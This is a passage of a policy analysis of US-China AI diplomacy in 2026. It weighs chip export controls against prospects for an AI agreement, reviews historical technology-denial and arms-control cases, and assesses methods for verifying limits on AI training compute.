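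After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If China accepts that description, the promise goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement.

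It isn't certain that China agreed to keep humans in control of military AI. The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz reports that the Chinese foreign ministry wrote of keeping AI under human control but didn't mention military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For now, it is best to treat the agreement as one official's account of a conversation. Even a signed version would govern only how armies use AI and would not restrict what companies build.

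Trump's remarks don't make the American position much clearer. He said both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

### What China did after the rule

China's promised countermeasures did not appear in the following week. Naval officers from the two countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss avoiding dangerous encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A new working group on farm trade met in Beijing on the 23rd and 24th, as Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports. Also on the 24th, eight days after the chip rule, China extended the suspension of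 its ban on mineral exports to the United States, although it could have let the ban return and blamed Washington.

On 26 November a Chinese spokesman, responding to a different American move, said that China reserved the right to take "necessary measures". Washington had announced plans for new tariffs the day before, including one of 20% on China.

The record of the AI dialogue is less clear. On 8 October, a reporter asked about its first meeting, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. United Daily News later reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. On 24 November, Abiri, the law professor who criticises talk of an AI race, wrote in a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin that the session was still to come. He suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers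 must do before they release a system.

It is unclear whether the session took place. An early December article in The Korea Times lists several recent meetings between the two countries but not this one. However, the article is mostly about military contacts and could easily have left it out. If the session was postponed, the chip rule would be only one possible reason, since the tariff announcement came two days before the planned date.

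### Whether China talks because America is ahead

Bessent says China is willing to discuss AI because the United States is ahead, which is close to McGuire's argument for maximum pressure. If he is right, chip controls help the talks by preserving the US lead.

The timing gives this view little support. The measured American lead in 2026 was close to its average for the previous three years, so the lead can't easily explain why China complained in Geneva in 2024 but agreed to an incident channel two years later.

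Bessent could reply that a seven-month lead means more than it used to. The best American models of 2026 can break into well-defended networks, which the 2024 models couldn't do, so Chinese leaders have more to fear from being behind. That may well be part of the explanation, but they also have reasons to worry about AI that don't depend on being behind. Chinese agencies had named loss of control over AI agents as a risk in May 2026, and a country would want a warning about another country's out-of-control agents even if it were ahead.

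China's public statements don't support Bessent's explanation either. In response to an American-led agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, its foreign ministry called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to exclusive "small circles", according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). These statements are weak evidence about motives, because a government negotiating out of fear would be unlikely to admit it. But they suggest that Beijing sees the controls as part of a wider attempt to shut it out.

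American officials say this is a misreading. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said in December that the United States wasn't pursuing the "strangulation of China" and that he thought the Chinese understood this. He also said Washington insists on a favourable balance of power in the region. Chinese leaders may believe both statements and still expect tighter controls.

The American lead probably does more to explain why Trump is willing to talk. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more leeway to approve these discussions. This is a smaller benefit than McGuire expects, and Chan thinks anything like an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Bessent told CNBC that the military agreement wouldn't affect competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead because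 it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### How far the sequence settles the argument

Tighter controls do not appear to make dialogue impossible, though that is the strongest claim against denial. China made the nuclear promise after two years of tightening, and in November 2026 Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety the same day a new control took effect.

The opposite claim, that pressure makes China negotiate, is also poorly supported. The main progress on AI came in September 2026, after Washington had loosened its chip rules. The two sides had agreed to hold a dialogue before the November restrictions, so the restrictions can't have produced it.

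It is hard to conclude much more from the record, because it covers only a handful of episodes, and tariffs, elections and hacking incidents were affecting relations at the same time. Some disagreements also have nothing to do with China's reaction to controls. For instance, The Korea Times reports that the two armed forces have made slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents because American officials disagree among themselves.

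Washington also chooses its controls with the talks in mind. Before leaving for Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". He had put off tougher chip limits, according to American media reports relayed by HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The talks survived the rule, but American officials may have expected them to. Closing every loophole at once, as McGuire recommends, could get a very different response. The 2025 Entity List extension reached much further into Chinese industry, and China's response that October was much harsher.

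Nothing the two governments have agreed to so far also requires either of them to give up chips, delay a model or let in inspectors. The record doesn't contradict critics of denial, who can reasonably argue that China would refuse to slow down while the United States was withholding chips, because a slowdown would keep it in second place.

But it doesn't support them either. Neither government seems to have proposed a slowdown, so we can't blame chip controls for the failure of one. Trump wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. To test this, an American president would have to propose a limit that also bound American companies, and Beijing would have to say whether it wanted the controls lifted in return.

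### What China can withhold

China can withhold minerals from the United States, though arguments for chip controls usually focus on what the United States can withhold from China. Mineral restrictions work faster than chip controls because a factory that runs out of a metal has to stop, while a developer that can't buy new chips can still use its old ones.

Mineral controls are a clumsy way to slow American AI, since they would probably hurt makers of cars, motors and weapons first. But Beijing can still use the threat of them to make a chip control more damaging than an American president will accept, as it seems to have done in 2025. Estimates of how big a lead "maximum pressure" would produce should account for the possibility that Washington might not be able to keep up the pressure.

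Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that China had suspended restrictions aimed at the United States but kept its export-control system. Exporters still need licences and may not sell to American military users. China's concessions of November 2025 were for a year, but its latest suspension lasts only two months, until 27 January 2027. Glaser thinks the dates roughly follow the trade truce, which expires on 10 January, so the shorter period isn't necessarily a response to the chip rule, though it does let Beijing reconsider sooner.

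China's leverage over minerals and Washington's over chips should both weaken with time, because Washington is urging other countries to find new sources of minerals and China is building its own chips. That gives each side a reason either to trade its leverage for concessions or to use it against the other before it loses value.

Congress may make a deal with Beijing harder. Lawmakers planned to add several chip measures to the annual defence bill in December 2026, according to UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress*. These would strengthen congressional oversight of chip licences for China, track licensed chips, close gaps in the rules on cloud computing and coordinate controls on chipmaking tools with allies. A president can suspend a Commerce Department rule in a few weeks, as Trump did in 2025, but would find it much harder to offer Beijing relief from a restriction written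 into law.

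## Historical cases of technology denial and arms control

The United States and China have held official talks on AI only since 2024, which is too short a time to show what denying technology to a rival does over decades. Earlier rivalries lasted long enough to show how denial turned out and whether stronger or weaker countries were more willing to accept limits.

### CoCom and the Soviet computer lag

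From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, CoCom had 17 members and no binding treaty, and only the United States controlled the resale of goods to third countries.

The Soviet Union lagged in computer technology. CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put it about three years behind in internal memory devices and more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. Soviet engineers copied many American microprocessors, but the copies came four to seven years after the originals. The gap was also growing. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reports that the United States led in 13 of 20 military technologies in 1986 and in 15 of 20 in 1990.

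It is much less clear that CoCom caused the lag. In 1985 the CIA's main explanations were rigid planning, production quotas, secrecy and managers who gained nothing by taking risks, and they did not include export controls. In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete computer-memory factory from Japan that could make 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months the factory made fewer than eight million, about 4% of its capacity for that period, apparently because Soviet metals were poor.

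The best evidence that denial mattered is a 1986 CIA estimate, cited in a history of the agency's analysis by James Noren, an economist there. Soviet advanced chips were eight to nine years behind American ones, but they might have been 18 to 19 years behind without Western equipment, much of it obtained illegally. If that is right, an airtight embargo could have doubled the lag. But according to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the same CIA report described the controls as only "possibly" a reason for the gap that existed. The estimate is therefore better evidence for closing loopholes than for the claim that CoCom, as it actually worked, held the Soviet Union back.

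The export controls had many loopholes. Between 1976 and 1980, Soviet agencies fulfilled more than 3,500 specific requests for Western hardware and documents, and about 70% of the items they acquired were under export controls. The most notorious case involved Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, which supplied milling machines and their control systems to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. The Soviet navy used them to make quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to track.

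Merton puts the value of the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale at $17 million. Estimates of the damage reached $30 billion, mainly because they assumed that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines. Even if the true damage was far smaller, a few machines clearly helped the Soviet submarine fleet a great deal. That is a good reason to guard chipmaking tools more closely than chips, since a smuggler would have to move thousands of chips to make a similar difference.

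*The economic consequences of geopolitical fragmentation* (Campos, Heid and Timini, 2024) estimates that all the barriers between East and West had the effect of a 48% tariff in 1951 and about 25% in the 1970s and 1980s. The barriers roughly halved trade between the blocs but reduced a typical Eastern country's annual consumption by only about 1%. These figures include the effects of central planning and of currencies that could not be freely exchanged, so CoCom's controls account for only part of them. A control on computers could also seriously harm a weapons programme without noticeably reducing a country's overall consumption.

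Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". That seems too generous, since much of their evidence is about smuggling and Soviet agencies bidding against each other for the same IBM computer. CoCom probably lengthened a lag that the Soviet system would have produced anyway.

China is much better at using technology than the Soviet Union was. Its companies sell computers around the world, and it has recruited engineers from firms such as ASML and TSMC. This makes the Soviet case hard to use as evidence for or against chip controls. Chinese developers can do more with American chips than Soviet ministries could with American computers, so denying them the chips should do more harm, but China is also more likely to learn to make its own.

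### Nuclear supplier controls

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for selling nuclear materials and equipment. The results varied widely between countries.

- **Pakistan** lost a French plant for extracting plutonium after American pressure on France. It enriched uranium instead, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts from European companies. It tested its first bombs in 1998.
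- **North Korea** based its plutonium reactor on a British design that was public, so there was little for suppliers to withhold. It tested a bomb in 2006.
- **Libya** bought centrifuge equipment from Khan's network but never managed to enrich uranium on any scale. It gave up in 2003, soon after the United States and its allies had intercepted a shipment.
- **South Korea and Taiwan** ended their programmes under American pressure. Both depended on the United States for protection, which gave Washington far more influence than supplier controls alone would have.

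The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that successful nuclear weapons programmes begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those begun later took about 17. But he mainly blames the slowdown on leaders who interfered with their own scientists. As with Soviet computers, bad management and foreign controls both slowed progress, and their effects are hard to separate.

AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment in that fewer companies can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each type of dual-use equipment on the suppliers' list has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But millions of customers have legitimate reasons to buy computing power, and few have legitimate reasons to buy centrifuge parts, so an inspector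 who finds an unexplained server has less cause for suspicion than one who finds an unexplained centrifuge.

Nuclear controls also had a clear threshold, since a country without enough plutonium or enriched uranium cannot build a bomb. Chip controls have no such threshold, because a Chinese developer with half as many chips can still build a model, though a somewhat worse or later one. Delaying a nuclear programme was most valuable when it left time for something else to end the programme, such as a change of policy or pressure from an ally, and chip controls likewise depend on somebody using the time they gain.

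### The oil embargo on Japan

People who warn against denial usually argue that it led to Pearl Harbor. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch East Indies did the same. According to EBSCO, Japan lost nearly 90% of its imported oil and had enough left for about three years of peace or a year and a half of war. According to the archive JACAR, the Japanese army increasingly believed that the country might run out of resources.

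Roosevelt may not have intended a complete embargo. Friar Musings' *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a blog post on the history of the war, explains that Roosevelt and his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, had left the terms of the freeze ambiguous so that they could adjust the pressure. Dean Acheson, a State Department official, enforced the freeze so strictly that oil shipments stopped almost entirely. According to Roll's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, he did this while Roosevelt was out of the country.

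Chip controls could go wrong in the same way. Licensing officials also have a lot of discretion, so Beijing might mistake one office's strictness for a deliberate change of policy.

Historians disagree about how far the embargo caused the war. It gave Japan's leaders a deadline, because every month of negotiation used up fuel that their navy would need, and it made the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies more tempting. But Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and had moved into southern Indochina before the freeze. Continuing to sell it oil would have helped it keep expanding by force.

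Some historians put more weight on the Hull Note of 26 November, which demanded that Japan withdraw from China and Indochina. Early postwar and revisionist accounts treated it as an ultimatum, according to Friar Musings' *From Dialogue to War*. But the fleet that attacked Pearl Harbor had sailed about a day before Hull delivered the note, although it had orders to turn back if the talks succeeded. The embargo probably affected the timing of Japan's attack more than the note did, but there would have been no embargo, and perhaps no war, without Japan's plans for conquest.

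Japan in 1941 fits the commitment problem closely. Its leaders could foresee a large, fast loss of power, and they thought an early attack had some chance of working. Chip controls put China under much less pressure, since it can keep using the chips it has and makes some of its own. CoCom restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for more than four decades without provoking a war. The comparison with 1941 would be much closer if Washington cut off everything at once and Chinese leaders believed the United States could soon use AI to disarm them.

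### Did the weaker side sign?

McGuire claims that China will accept limits on AI only if it is far behind and expects to stay there. The table lists five attempts at arms control under different balances of power.

| Attempt | Balance of power | What it limited | How countries checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | the United States could outbuild Japan | battleships and aircraft carriers, in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan | reports on new ships, no inspections | Japan gave notice in 1934 and left at the end of 1936 |
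| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American nuclear monopoly | all dangerous nuclear work, under an international authority | the authority's own inspectors (proposed) | the Soviet Union rejected it |
| Hotline and test-ban agreements, 1963 | the United States had several times as many warheads | nuclear tests everywhere except underground | air sampling, other sensors and satellites | still in force |
| SALT and anti-missile agreements, 1972 | rough parity | launchers for long-range missiles, and missile defences | mainly satellites | the launcher limits expired in 1977, and the United States left the other treaty in 2002 |
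| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | rough nuclear parity, but a failing Soviet economy | all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | inspectors on site | the United States left in 2019 |

The Baruch Plan is the clearest case of a big lead failing to bring agreement. The United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and objected to the inspections and to losing its veto over punishments. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans still had their weapons and knowledge. A Chinese official could raise the same objection to an AI slowdown that leaves the chip controls in place.

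McGuire could fairly reply that the Soviet Union refused because it expected to catch up, which it did in 1949. But the United States had tried to keep it from catching up. During the war, the United States and Britain began buying up the world's uranium ore, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years. It took four, with help from spies and from ore in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Maximum pressure works as McGuire describes only if the weaker side agrees that it can't catch up, and here even the stronger side badly misjudged how long catching up would take.

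McGuire's own example is the 1963 agreements that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. He slightly understates the progress made before the crisis, since both countries had stopped testing from late 1958 to 1961 and had signed the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica and allowed inspections. He is right that the crisis made agreement easier, but the test ban still allowed underground testing. Because the Soviet Union was behind, it both signed this modest treaty and spent the following years building enough missiles to reach parity.

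China was much further behind and refused to sign the test ban, which it called a fraud that protected the superpowers' monopoly. It tested its first bomb in 1964. It had also been under an embargo that was at first stricter than the one on the Soviet Union, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. Weakness didn't make China more willing to accept limits, though Mao's government is an imperfect guide to today's.

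The 1972 agreements suggest that parity makes a deal easier, because a freeze left neither country clearly behind. They also offer some evidence that pressure can bring a rival to negotiate. In June 1968, three days after the Senate backed funding for an American missile defence, the Soviet foreign minister announced that Moscow was ready for talks. Moscow may have decided this before the vote, but it did want to limit American defences, and Washington agreed to limit them. McGuire's plan would rule out that kind of trade.

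The Washington Naval Treaty is probably the best evidence for McGuire's argument. Japan was spending nearly half its budget on its armed forces and couldn't win a building race against the United States. It wanted 70% of American tonnage but settled for 60%, which American codebreakers already knew it would accept. Japan's leaders signed because they expected the gap between the two navies to widen without a treaty.

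But to get that signature, the United States scrapped ships it was already building and promised not to fortify Guam and the Philippines, which made Japan safer in its own region. Many Japanese officers still saw the lower ratio as a humiliation, and their side eventually won the argument at home. The treaty held back battleship building for about 14 years, which would be an extraordinary success for an AI agreement, but it had not reduced Japan's ambitions by the time Japan left.

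The 1987 missile treaty also fits McGuire's claim fairly well. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and Moscow accepted inspectors it had resisted for decades. That year, the CIA thought economic trouble had made Mikhail Gorbachev more likely to seek arms control. But pressure had failed at first. Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983 when new American missiles arrived in Europe, and the deal came only under Gorbachev, whose aims differed from those of earlier Soviet leaders.

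Chinese strategists seem to have drawn the opposite lesson from these concessions. McGuire himself reports that leading Chinese military writers believe the concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. If Chinese leaders share that belief, being further behind would make them more afraid of signing an agreement.

The cases don't support the claim that a wider gap is enough to produce an agreement. In 1922 and 1987, the weaker country signed when it couldn't afford the race, and the stronger one also gave something up. Chip controls might eventually convince Beijing that it can't keep up, but China is spending heavily on its own chips and turning down American ones, which suggests it hasn't given up. The cases also don't show that denial prevents agreements. CoCom was in force when the 1963, 1972 and 1987 agreements were signed, and the Toshiba scandal became public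 in the same year as the 1987 missile treaty.

These are only a few cases, and people cite the ones that suit their argument. Those worried about provocation cite 1941, while those who favour pressure cite 1963 or 1987. Governments also negotiate when they think they might succeed, so studying treaties misses many rivalries in which nobody tried to negotiate.

Both strategies would limit AI, which companies also want for ordinary work, whereas a country could give up battleships without making its businesses poorer. The historical evidence is too coarse to detect small delays. Historians can't say whether CoCom delayed the Soviet Union by one year or five, while the argument about chip controls is often over delays of a few months.

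The 1972 agreements took two and a half years to negotiate. Recently, a new AI model has taken the lead about every seven weeks, and at that rate the lead would change about 18 times during negotiations of that length. Negotiators would probably have to limit something that changes more slowly, such as the number of chips in a data centre.

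## Whether restraint could be verified and how chip controls could support a deal

A limit on chips or computing would go out of date more slowly than a limit on particular models, but each government would need to know that the other was keeping to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the number of operations a developer may use to train one model. The members would track AI chips and check how companies use them. Inspectors would have to answer three questions:

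1. Where are the advanced chips?
2. Is a declared data centre using its chips for a training run above the limit?
3. Does either country have a large data centre that it hasn't declared?

Hidden clusters would be the hardest part of a deal to verify. Suppose the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in proposals for regulating AI. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, would reach it in about a month. Such a cluster would have less than a quarter of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates smugglers have brought into China. But at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it would draw about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

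### What inspectors could use

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of monitoring AI computing and enforcing limits on it. The ratings are one academic's reading of published work, so they may miss secret progress by chip companies or intelligence agencies. The table lists the methods that matter most for a deal between rivals.

| Method | What it could show | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
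|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | who rents large amounts of compute | usable now | misses companies that own their chips |
| Power and heat monitoring | where large data centres are | usable now for rough detection | can't tell AI from other heavy computing |
| On-site inspection | which chips a declared site has | usable now | takes many people and isn't continuous |
| Chip registry | who owns each chip | near-term | misses chips that nobody registers |
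| Location checks by software | roughly where a chip is | near-term | don't show who is using it |
| Meters built into chips | how much computing a chip has done | needs research | no working prototype |
| Proof of training | how a developer trained a model | needs research | unproven on frontier models |
| Joint approval of training runs | that both governments agreed to a run | speculative | no prototype |

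A registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record each change of owner. Belfield thinks it could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal takes four milliseconds to go there and back, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out mainland China. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. It would help against smuggling but not against Chinese companies renting chips abroad, because a chip rented in Malaysia would still be where its owner said it was.

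Satellites with infrared cameras can find undeclared data centres by their heat, and electricity records can show roughly how much computing they do. Such monitoring works better as training runs get bigger. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which an ordinary building could supply. Belfield expects that the largest run possible by 2030 would need five gigawatts, about 33,000 times as much. However, Ansari reports that no published study measures how often power monitoring would misidentify other work, such as climate modelling, as AI training.

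Inspectors inside a data centre still have to find out what the chips are doing. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. A method called proof of training would provide stronger evidence. The developer saves copies of the model during training and records the data it used, and an inspector reruns a short stretch of the training to check that it turns one saved copy into the next. The two sides could do the rerun on a neutral cluster they both trust, to protect the developer's secrets.

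Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If a forbidden training run used 5% of the chips in a data centre, checking 90 at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁹⁰). But this assumes a test that reliably shows whether a chip was used in the run, and proof of training isn't yet good enough for that.

The most ambitious proposals build the limit into the chip. One design adds up to 10,000 security circuits, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip stops if the authorities don't renew it. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but Ansari reports that nobody has manufactured the design or tested it against physical attack. The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it does, but its makers designed them to find faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. It also has a secure mode that can confirm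 what software it is running. In the work Ansari reviewed, that mode covered only one chip at a time, while frontier training uses thousands.

A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the security on a single chip, but doing the same to thousands would be impractical. Ansari therefore argues that the hardware needn't be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces inspectors can find. International nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. A bigger danger is that a government could plant a hidden weakness in every chip, either in the design or at the factory.

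Time is a serious problem for all the built-in methods, which Ansari expects to take six to eight years or more, including about four to get enough of the new chips into use. A programme that began now would finish in about 2032 at the earliest. Ansari thinks the United States and its allies could lose their hold on advanced chipmaking, and with it the power to require such features, between 2032 and 2036. An agreement in the next few years would therefore have to rely on records, satellites and inspectors.

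A fixed limit on training compute would also allow more capable models over time. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, then after two years the limit would allow models that take eight times as much compute to train today. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and smaller training runs are easier to hide. A cheat could also spread a run over several sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though these are much smaller than frontier models.

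### Is verification impossible?

McGuire writes that any AI safety agreement with China would be "impossible to verify", but doesn't explain why. Yet in the same essay he expects superior American AI to deter China from cheating once the lead is big enough. If American AI could detect cheating at that point, verification is possible in principle, and McGuire needs to explain why satellites, spies and inspectors couldn't do some of it now.

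His later essay, from September 2026, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* is more hopeful. He writes that the two countries will eventually need a negotiated agreement, and notes that Washington and Moscow verified their arms treaties before 1987 almost entirely with their own intelligence, such as satellite photographs. That precedent for a deal without inspectors is only partly useful, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show what a data centre is computing.

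David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the same objection more bluntly when he told Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman replies that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. That is true of arms control generally, but engineers haven't yet built enforceable brakes for AI.

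Whether McGuire and Sacks are right depends on what the agreement limits. A ban on new data centres above a certain size would be fairly easy to check from outside. A limit on training runs in declared data centres would be harder to check but looks feasible if both governments let inspectors in. A ban on research into better algorithms would be close to impossible to check, because a small team could break it with a modest number of chips. The 2025 proposal for an international agreement includes both limits on training and legal prohibitions on dangerous research, and the prohibitions would be much harder to verify.

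Verification also only has to catch large violations before the cheating country gains a decisive advantage. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which advises Washington to talk with Beijing but not sign a treaty, warns that a country could stay in a treaty while secretly developing AI, and would lose little by doing so. The current American lead gives Washington some protection against this. China has no such protection, so it has more reason to want inspectors in its rival's data centres.

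Resistance to inspections may come from Americans. Belfield recalls that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. AI companies already keep some secrets from the evaluators they invite in, and they would be far more worried about inspectors from China. Belfield suggests letting inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

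### How chip controls affect the counting

To enforce chip controls, a government has to know who buys chips and where they go. Licence applications under the November 2026 rule on rented chips will tell officials about some clusters they might otherwise have missed. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that their AI chips stay in authorised places, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). An agreement between the two countries would need much the same records and could start with these.

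But controls also make some of the chip trade harder to track. ChinaTalk's estimates of Chinese compute give a rough idea of how much harder. The high estimate is 1.4 times the low one for legally imported chips, about twice for Chinese-made chips, three times for rented chips, and nearly seven times for smuggled chips. Without the controls, some of the smuggled chips would have been ordinary sales recorded by Nvidia.

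China's own supply chain is a bigger problem in the long run. Washington can require Nvidia to build location checks or meters into its chips, but it can't require Huawei to do so. Chinese companies already make about a third of China's compute, and that share will probably grow. Inspectors could count Huawei's chips as they left SMIC's factories, which are few enough to watch, but only if Beijing agreed. Otherwise, outsiders would have to keep estimating how many chips Huawei makes.

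The effect of controls on counting chips therefore depends partly on whether they speed up Chinese chipmaking. A game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues, which Ansari cites, found that very strict controls can accelerate a rival's innovation, while lax ones let smuggling continue. That favours controls strict enough to keep chips traceable, but the model doesn't show whether the current rules are too strict or too lax. Tracking features could also deter Chinese buyers. Beijing summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and it is unlikely to welcome chips that report their location to Americans.

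### Trade throttling

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't agree to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. Throttling presumably means restricting the trade that Chinese AI depends on, above all in chips. The subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, can be read as a description of the bargain, with Washington giving up throttling in exchange for a slowdown.

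McGuire starts from a similar view of China. In his September essay, he finds no case of a country that was behind accepting limits on a critical technology before it concluded that it had lost the race. But he wants to tighten controls until Beijing concludes that it has lost. Under Goldstein and Salib's approach, by contrast, the threat is useful because Washington can withdraw it.

A bargain of this kind could work in several ways. One possible version, for illustration, would go like this:

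1. Washington proposes a limit on training runs that binds American companies too, and says it will tighten its chip controls by a certain date if Beijing refuses.
2. Both countries declare their large data centres and admit inspectors.
3. American companies stop at the limit. Chinese companies carry on until they reach it.
4. Washington relaxes its controls in stages as the inspections succeed, and restores them if China cheats.

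The limit in the third step is meant to keep China from being stuck in second place. If both countries froze at their current levels, China would stay about seven months behind. A common limit would let it catch up, but the United States would then have to give up its lead, and McGuire finds no precedent for that either.

China could cheat at the second step by hiding a data centre full of smuggled or Chinese-made chips. The United States could cheat at the third by letting a company carry on in secret, or at the fourth by keeping its controls after Chinese companies had admitted inspectors. Since the United States would get its inspections before it had to relax any controls, China would probably demand some relief earlier.

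For the threat to work, Washington also has to hold some controls back. If it had already closed every loophole, as McGuire recommends, it would have little left to threaten and could only offer to relax controls. The November rule, which came six weeks after Goldstein and Salib's article, used up some of this leverage, although Washington can still grant or refuse individual licences.

Many American analysts dislike any such exchange. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2026 that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which China would promise stronger safety measures and get advanced chips in return. That is sensible if the promises are vague, since China would have the chips whether or not it kept its promises. The objection is weaker if China accepts a numerical limit and inspectors can check it.

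### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposed a different exchange in 2024, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether each country's regulation met them. Only countries that took part and passed could import advanced chips in large quantities. A country that later complied could apply again.

The threat is continued denial. Belfield thinks it would work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't simply stockpile them and then ignore the rules. The agreement would develop in four phases:

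1. The United States and its allies give advanced chips identity numbers and set up a registry.
2. Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Chip designers add features such as location checks and remote shut-off.
4. Members withhold chips from countries outside the agency's system.

China would probably not be a member at first. Belfield expects the agency to begin among American allies, because China objects to export controls and Western countries fear espionage. The early phases would therefore look to Beijing much like the existing controls with better enforcement. Belfield replies that the 2024 controls cut China off from advanced chips altogether, while the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access. That advantage is smaller now that Washington lets companies apply to sell H200s to China without the agreement's conditions.

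If China joined a deal, its government could cheat by passing inspections, importing the chips and then using them for a secret training run. Remote shut-off could stop this, but it would also let Americans turn off Chinese data centres in a dispute, which few governments would accept. The United States could cheat by changing the standards each time China was about to meet them. It could also break the rules with little fear of losing its chip supply, since American companies design the best chips and US allies make most of them.

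Both designs thus give Washington a way to pressure Beijing but give Beijing little way to pressure Washington. Requiring both governments to approve each large training run would be more even-handed, but Ansari rates this method as speculative. For now, China's strongest guarantee would probably be its control of rare earths.

### Would Beijing believe an offer to lift controls?

Washington can relax its controls quickly, but it has seldom done so in a way that Beijing could have predicted. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision about three months later. In August it let Nvidia and AMD sell to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, after first asking for 20% (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). That month Trump said he wouldn't make a deal on the far more advanced Blackwell chip, then added that he possibly would (WBUR, *A strange turn in the AI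 chip race with China*, 2026). By December his administration was offering the H200, which is much better than the H20, for 25%. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again.

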